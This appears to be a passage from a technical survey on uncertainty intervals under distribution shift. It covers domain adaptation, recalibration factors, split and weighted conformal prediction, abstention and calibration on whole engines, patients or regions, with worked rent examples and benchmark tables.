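Training with noise usually requires known targets for the noisy inputs, but domain adaptation does not. Agarwal and colleagues trained their lensing network on both clean and noisy images but gave it the true radius only for the clean ones. They added a penalty to the variance head's usual loss that measures how much the distribution of internal features differs between clean and noisy images. Reducing this penalty makes the features of noisy images more like those of clean ones before they reach the later layers, which predict the mean and variance.

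| Run | Error on noisy images, without adaptation | Error on noisy images, with adaptation | Growth of error, with adaptation | Growth of predicted standard deviation, with adaptation | Growth ratio, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 43.6 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 28.7 | 42.5 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.1 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 51.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
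| 5 | 24.0 | 55.1 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The growth ratios are much better and vary less between runs. Agarwal and colleagues found the adapted network only slightly overconfident on noisy images. The improvement came from errors growing less on those images, not from wider intervals, since the predicted standard deviation still barely changed.

Part of the reason is that the adapted networks were already worse on clean images, where their errors were about two to three times as large as without adaptation and their predicted standard deviations were two to three and a half times as large. On noisy images, adaptation increased the error in runs 2 and 5, though the median error across the five runs fell by 21%. The paper reports that adaptation roughly doubled accuracy on noisy images, but this compares the unadapted network from run 4 with the adapted one from run 2. In some other runs,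 the networks failed completely, predicting a mean or variance of zero, and the study left these runs out.

The method prevents the average interval from widening. If clean and noisy images have exactly the same distribution of features, a variance head that computes widths from those features must produce the same distribution of widths for both. The unchanged widths are appropriate only if the network can recover the radius equally well from either kind of image. Where noise has hidden faint arcs, the error will grow without any increase in the average width.

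## Recalibration, conformal intervals and abstention

A modeller can correct a trained network's intervals using its errors on held-out data. Unlike domain adaptation, this leaves the network unchanged. The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number. Conformal prediction sets the interval width from ranked held-out errors and guarantees coverage under certain conditions. Its weighted form can return an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining.

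### One factor for every interval

Let the corrected standard deviation be $s\sigma_i$. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) chooses the factor $s$ that makes $m$ held-out targets most probable under a normal distribution, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=m\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

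$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i^2},$$

so the best factor is simply the z-RMS on the held-out data. Tangsali and colleagues used this formula for their rescaled intervals, and for the crash simulations they fitted a separate factor for each time step.

If a network's standard deviations are half the right size everywhere, the z-RMS is 2 and doubling them corrects every interval. But the factor cancels out of the growth ratio:

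$$\frac{s\bar\sigma_{\text{shift}}/s\bar\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{shift}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}=\frac{\bar\sigma_{\text{shift}}/\bar\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{shift}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}.$$

Rescaling by $s$ also leaves the ranking of inputs by width and the width-error correlation unchanged, because $s$ is positive. Suppose the rent network predicts standard deviations of €50 for familiar flats and €55 for larger ones, but its errors have standard deviations of €100 and €200. Then $s$ is 2, which gives the €100 and €110 of the earlier example and the same 72% coverage for larger flats. Rescaling corrects the intervals for familiar flats, but the intervals for larger flats are still only 10% wider than those, although the errors are twice as large.

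More flexible corrections can change the growth ratio. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction using Ensembles* (2021) fits a rising curve from predicted variance to squared error. The curve can stretch wide intervals more than narrow ones while keeping their order, but there are no errors to fit it to at widths beyond those in the held-out data. Another method bins held-out points by predicted uncertainty and fits one factor per bin.

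*Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) warns that intervals can be right on average at each predicted width but wrong for particular inputs. For example, a network might predict an error standard deviation of €100 for both studios and large flats when the true values are €75 and €120. If the two are equally common, their errors have a root mean square of €100, so bin-wise scaling leaves the prediction unchanged. The 95% intervals cover 99% of the studios and 90% of the large flats.

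### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces the root mean square with a quantile:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ points, and train the network on the training set only.
2. Give each calibration point a score, such as its absolute error $|y_i-\mu(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores. For coverage $1-\alpha$, let $q$ be the score with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
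4. Give every new input the interval $\mu(x)\pm q$.

With 99 calibration flats and 95% coverage, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If that is €190, every interval extends €190 to either side.

The guarantee requires the new point to be *exchangeable* with the calibration points, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new flat's error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than $q$ is at least 95%. This holds for any network and any noise distribution. If no two errors are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. With fewer than 19 calibration points, the rank required for 95% coverage is larger than $n$, so only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee that coverage.

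The guarantee concerns an average over calibration sets and new inputs, so coverage can still be poor for some kinds of flat. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that any method guaranteeing coverage at almost every value of a continuous input, whatever the data distribution, would need intervals of infinite expected length.

Dividing each error by $\sigma(x_i)$ before ranking gives intervals $\mu(x)\pm q\sigma(x)$, whose width varies with the input. This amounts to rescaling by $q/1.96$, so the growth ratio and the ranking are again unchanged. The quantile is less sensitive to gross errors than the z-RMS. In the earlier example of ninety-nine standardised residuals of 0.5 and one of 8.7, the z-RMS gives a factor of 1.00, whereas the conformal interval shrinks to $\pm0.5\sigma$. Conformalised quantile regression starts from a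 predicted band and adds the same margin to both ends, which also preserves the ranking, but a positive margin reduces the relative growth in width.

Tibshirani and colleagues examined how conformal intervals perform without exchangeability, using 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data and calibrated nominal 90% intervals on another quarter. The intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test points, but 82.2% when they resampled the test points to favour certain inputs. The median width stayed the same because the method does not take into account where the new inputs lie.

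### Weighting the calibration errors

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration points that resemble the new data. Its weights are density ratios,

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of source and target inputs. For a new input $x$, calibration error $i$ receives a share of the total weight, and the new point receives the rest:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

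The error of the new point is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width $q$ is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. If $p_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\alpha$, the calibration points' weights sum to less than $1-\alpha$, and the interval is infinite. For 95% coverage, this happens when $w(x)$ is more than one nineteenth of the calibration points' total weight.

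Of the training flats, 80% were studios, with noise of €60, and 20% were large, with noise of €150. The later listings reverse these proportions, so studios have weight $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and large flats have weight 4. With a big calibration set and a perfect mean prediction, unweighted intervals extend €177 to either side and cover 81% of the later listings. Weighting raises this to €279 and restores 95% coverage on average. But the width is still the same for every flat, so the intervals cover 94% of large flats and practically all studios.

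The weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j w(x_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}.$$

With 80 studios and 20 large flats in the calibration set, the total weight is 100 and the effective sample size is 31. A new large flat has a weight of 4, which is below the limit of $100/19=5.3$, so its interval is finite. With only 40 studios and 10 large flats, the limit falls to 2.6 and every large flat gets an infinite interval. The source density is zero at 150 square metres, so a flat of that size has an infinite density ratio, and its interval stays infinite however many smaller flats are added to the calibration set.

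Prediction in even a small region can require many calibration points. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the density ratio, used as the weight, is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Since the weights average 1 over the source data, a finite 95% interval for a test point in that region requires roughly 400 calibration points in total, compared with about 19 for a test point elsewhere.

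Modellers rarely know the ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs by training a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs. The classifier's probability of "target" divided by its probability of "source" gives the weight, up to a constant that cancels. The guarantee is exact only for exact weights, though in the wing-noise test estimated weights raised coverage to 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for exact weights.

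Estimated ratios can also become extreme where the two datasets barely overlap. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps them and compensates by aiming for slightly higher coverage. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) choose capped weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs. Their method can also restrict answers to targets with enough similar calibration data. For classification, they prove a bound on the coverage error with one term for the remaining mismatch and another proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{ESS}}$, where ESS is the effective sample size.

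### When the weighted method answers

In their October 2026 engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues applied weighted conformal prediction to quantile bands from boosted trees, estimating the weights with logistic regression. In the table, "no answer" is the share of test points with an infinite interval, and coverage is measured on the remaining points.

| Dataset | Overlapping shift: ESS | No answer | Coverage | Hard shift: ESS | No answer | Coverage |
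|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 46 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 367 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 33 | 68% | 0.95 |

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% across the five extrapolation datasets. Only four datasets had any remaining points, and coverage of those points was close to 95% on three of them. On the fourth, the concrete data, only about eight points per run remained, and the intervals covered 67% of them.

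None of the concrete test specimens should have received a finite interval. All were older than any specimen in the source data, so the true density ratio was infinite for every one. Logistic regression always gives finite ratios, and for a few specimens the estimate was small enough to produce a finite interval.

Small calibration samples explain most of the abstention under overlapping shift. For six datasets, Lawal and colleagues knew the formula that had assigned rows to the source, so they repeated the test with exact weights. The method abstained on 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage of the answered points was 0.94 and 0.95, respectively. Better weight estimates would therefore not have reduced abstention.

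The effective sample size alone is not a sufficient warning of abstention. On the naval data under hard shift it was 86, which would be ample for many new points, yet every interval was infinite. The formula includes only calibration points, while abstention also depends on the weight of the new point. A monitoring system should therefore track both the effective sample size and the new point's weight.

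Weighting improved the intervals where data overlapped. On the six datasets with exact weights, the unweighted version of the same method covered 0.91 of points on average and 0.83 in the worst subgroup. The weighted version abstained on some points and covered 0.95 and 0.92 of the rest. Part of this gain may come from abstaining on difficult points.

An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it also counts as a success under the guarantee. A method that abstains on 76% of points can therefore meet a 95% guarantee overall while covering only 79% of the points it answers. For this reason, Lawal and colleagues report coverage of answered points together with the abstention rate.

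### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Density ratios compare only inputs, so they cannot detect a change in the relation between input and target. In the earlier inflation example, the rent of a 60-square-metre flat rises by €150. If the mix of flats stays the same, every weight equals 1 and the weighted and unweighted intervals are identical. With noise of €100, the old 95% interval covers 68% of the new rents.

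*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same failure in a model that answers questions under pressure from its peers' answers. The questions are the same in calibration and testing, but the pressure changes the model's output. The weights could not account for this even if we knew which questions would come under pressure. Adding the peers' messages to the input would turn the problem into covariate shift, as adding "furnished" would for rents. But the weights would then require knowing the ratio between pressured and ordinary contexts, and an attacker can choose the pressure.

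In the engineering benchmark's two conditional shifts, the inputs overlapped, so the weighted method gave intervals for 63% of turbofan points and 32% of air-quality points. Those intervals had good coverage, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same under a stronger conditional shift.

Unlabelled data also cannot confirm that a shift is purely covariate. Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, used density ratios to estimate how nominal 90% intervals would perform on quasar candidates without spectra. Boosted-tree intervals covered 88% of 13,538 quasars with known redshifts, but an estimated 79% of the candidates. For TabPFN, the figures were 90% and 91%. Both estimates for the candidates are imprecise because the effective sample size was only about 220 quasars, or 1.6% of the test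 set. They also assume that quasars with the same measurements have the same distribution of redshifts in both groups. This assumption could fail if astronomers chose targets using information missing from the inputs, such as changes in brightness. Checking it would require redshifts for the candidates.

### Calibrating on whole engines, patients or regions

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift in the inputs. The turbofan dataset contains many readings from each engine, and its users want predictions for new engines. If a modeller assigns readings to the calibration set at random, most calibration readings come from engines the model has trained on. The model's errors on these readings are smaller than its errors on a new engine, so the intervals are too narrow.

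Lawal and colleagues compared calibrating on whole held-out engines with calibrating on randomly chosen readings. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 0.96 of readings from new engines when calibrated on whole engines, but 0.90 when calibrated on random readings. In the worst band of remaining engine life, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Calibrating on random readings also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, which could look like an improvement to someone who checked only their width.

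The relevant unit depends on where people will use the predictions. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026) predicts forces inside patients' joints from video. For each held-out patient, it computes the rescaling factors from errors on the other patients. A model intended for new hospitals or new patches of sky likewise needs calibration data from whole hospitals or patches that it did not train on. The number of units matters more than the number of measurements. If the errors within each engine were identical, 5,000 readings from 20 engines would amount to 20 calibration points.

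A unit can also be a region of the input range. In *Learning When Black-Hole Hair Is Observable*, Palomino Ylla (2026) simulated 121 black holes on a grid of two physical parameters and trained models to recover the parameters from simulated observations. The parameters set how strongly a black hole departs from the standard one and how that departure changes with distance. The table shows median coverage of nominal 90% intervals across models and sets of observations.

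| Test systems | Strength | Change with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| A withheld block of the grid | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| A withheld edge of the grid | 50.9% | 66.0% |

Each black hole contributed only one example, so repeated measurements did not cause the drop. In every test, Palomino Ylla drew the calibration systems at random from those outside the test set, so they lay among the training systems, unlike those in a withheld block or edge. Calibrating on other withheld blocks would probably suit the block test better, but the edge test has no comparable region beyond the remaining data to calibrate on.

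Individual coverage values are also uncertain because each test had about 20 calibration systems. Eleven of the 121 systems were physically identical. Counting them as one lowered coverage of the second parameter to 76.3% for blocks and 50.9% for edges.

### Redshift intervals within subgroups

Soriano and colleagues corrected their galaxy redshift intervals with conformal factors, one for each 0.1-wide bin of reference redshift. For each factor, they divided the bin's calibration errors by the Bayesian network's predicted standard deviations and took the 68% quantile. The uncorrected intervals were generally too wide at low redshifts and too narrow at high ones. After correction, intervals from the networks trained on bright galaxies had close to 68% coverage across the bright sample's whole redshift range. On the faint sample, coverage was about right between redshifts of 0.3 and 1.5, but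 the intervals stayed too narrow elsewhere.

Users don't have a reference redshift for a new galaxy, so a usable version would need bins based on something known in advance, such as brightness or the predicted redshift. Its coverage within bins of reference redshift could then look poor even if its intervals were right. By analogy, if the correct interval for the cost of a group of identical flats is €1,004 to €1,396, coverage is zero among those that turn out to cost more than €1,396.

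*DEmP2026* (2026), a generative network with calibrated redshift distributions, shows this difference. Its 68% intervals contained the reference redshift for about 67% of all test galaxies, and for 66.7% to 68.1% in every brightness bin. For galaxies with reference redshifts above 3, coverage was only 35% to 55%, which the paper treats as an expected result of selecting galaxies by their reference redshift. The single calibration fitted to all galaxies also gave low coverage, 60%, for those with less precise reference redshifts.

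Poor coverage in a brightness group is a more serious failure, because brightness is known before prediction. In *CD-split and HPD-split* (2020), several conformal methods used 5,000 calibration galaxies to produce nominal 80% intervals. All had close to 80% coverage for bright galaxies but not for faint ones, even though the intervals widened for faint galaxies.

### A very wide interval or no answer

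When a flat has no similar flats in the training data, a method can return a wide interval or abstain. A finite interval can be enough to make a decision even if it is wide. For example, an owner who needs at least €1,500 a month for a 150-square-metre flat can proceed if the interval runs from €1,600 to €4,400. The interval can also be used in later calculations, such as estimating the likely income from a whole building.

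The usefulness of a wide interval depends on where its width came from. For a Gaussian process far from its data, the kernel largely determines the width. A user who sees "95%" beside such an interval may take the figure for a measured probability when it reflects a modelling choice. A wide interval is best justified when outside knowledge supports it. Lawal and colleagues suggest using physical constraints, such as a known limit or a response that can only increase, or a few labelled measurements from the new conditions.

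Abstention avoids giving an unsupported number and identifies the cases that need another source of information. A surveyor can value the flat, or an engineer can take a measurement or apply a safety margin. But someone has to do that work, and frequent abstention can make a model nearly useless. On the yacht data, the weighted method abstained on 76% of points under overlapping shift, even though the source data included some similar cases.

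Abstention is better when a measurement or expert judgement costs less than acting on a bad prediction. If a decision cannot wait, a wide interval is more useful, provided it is reported with the assumption behind its width and a warning that no calibration data support it.
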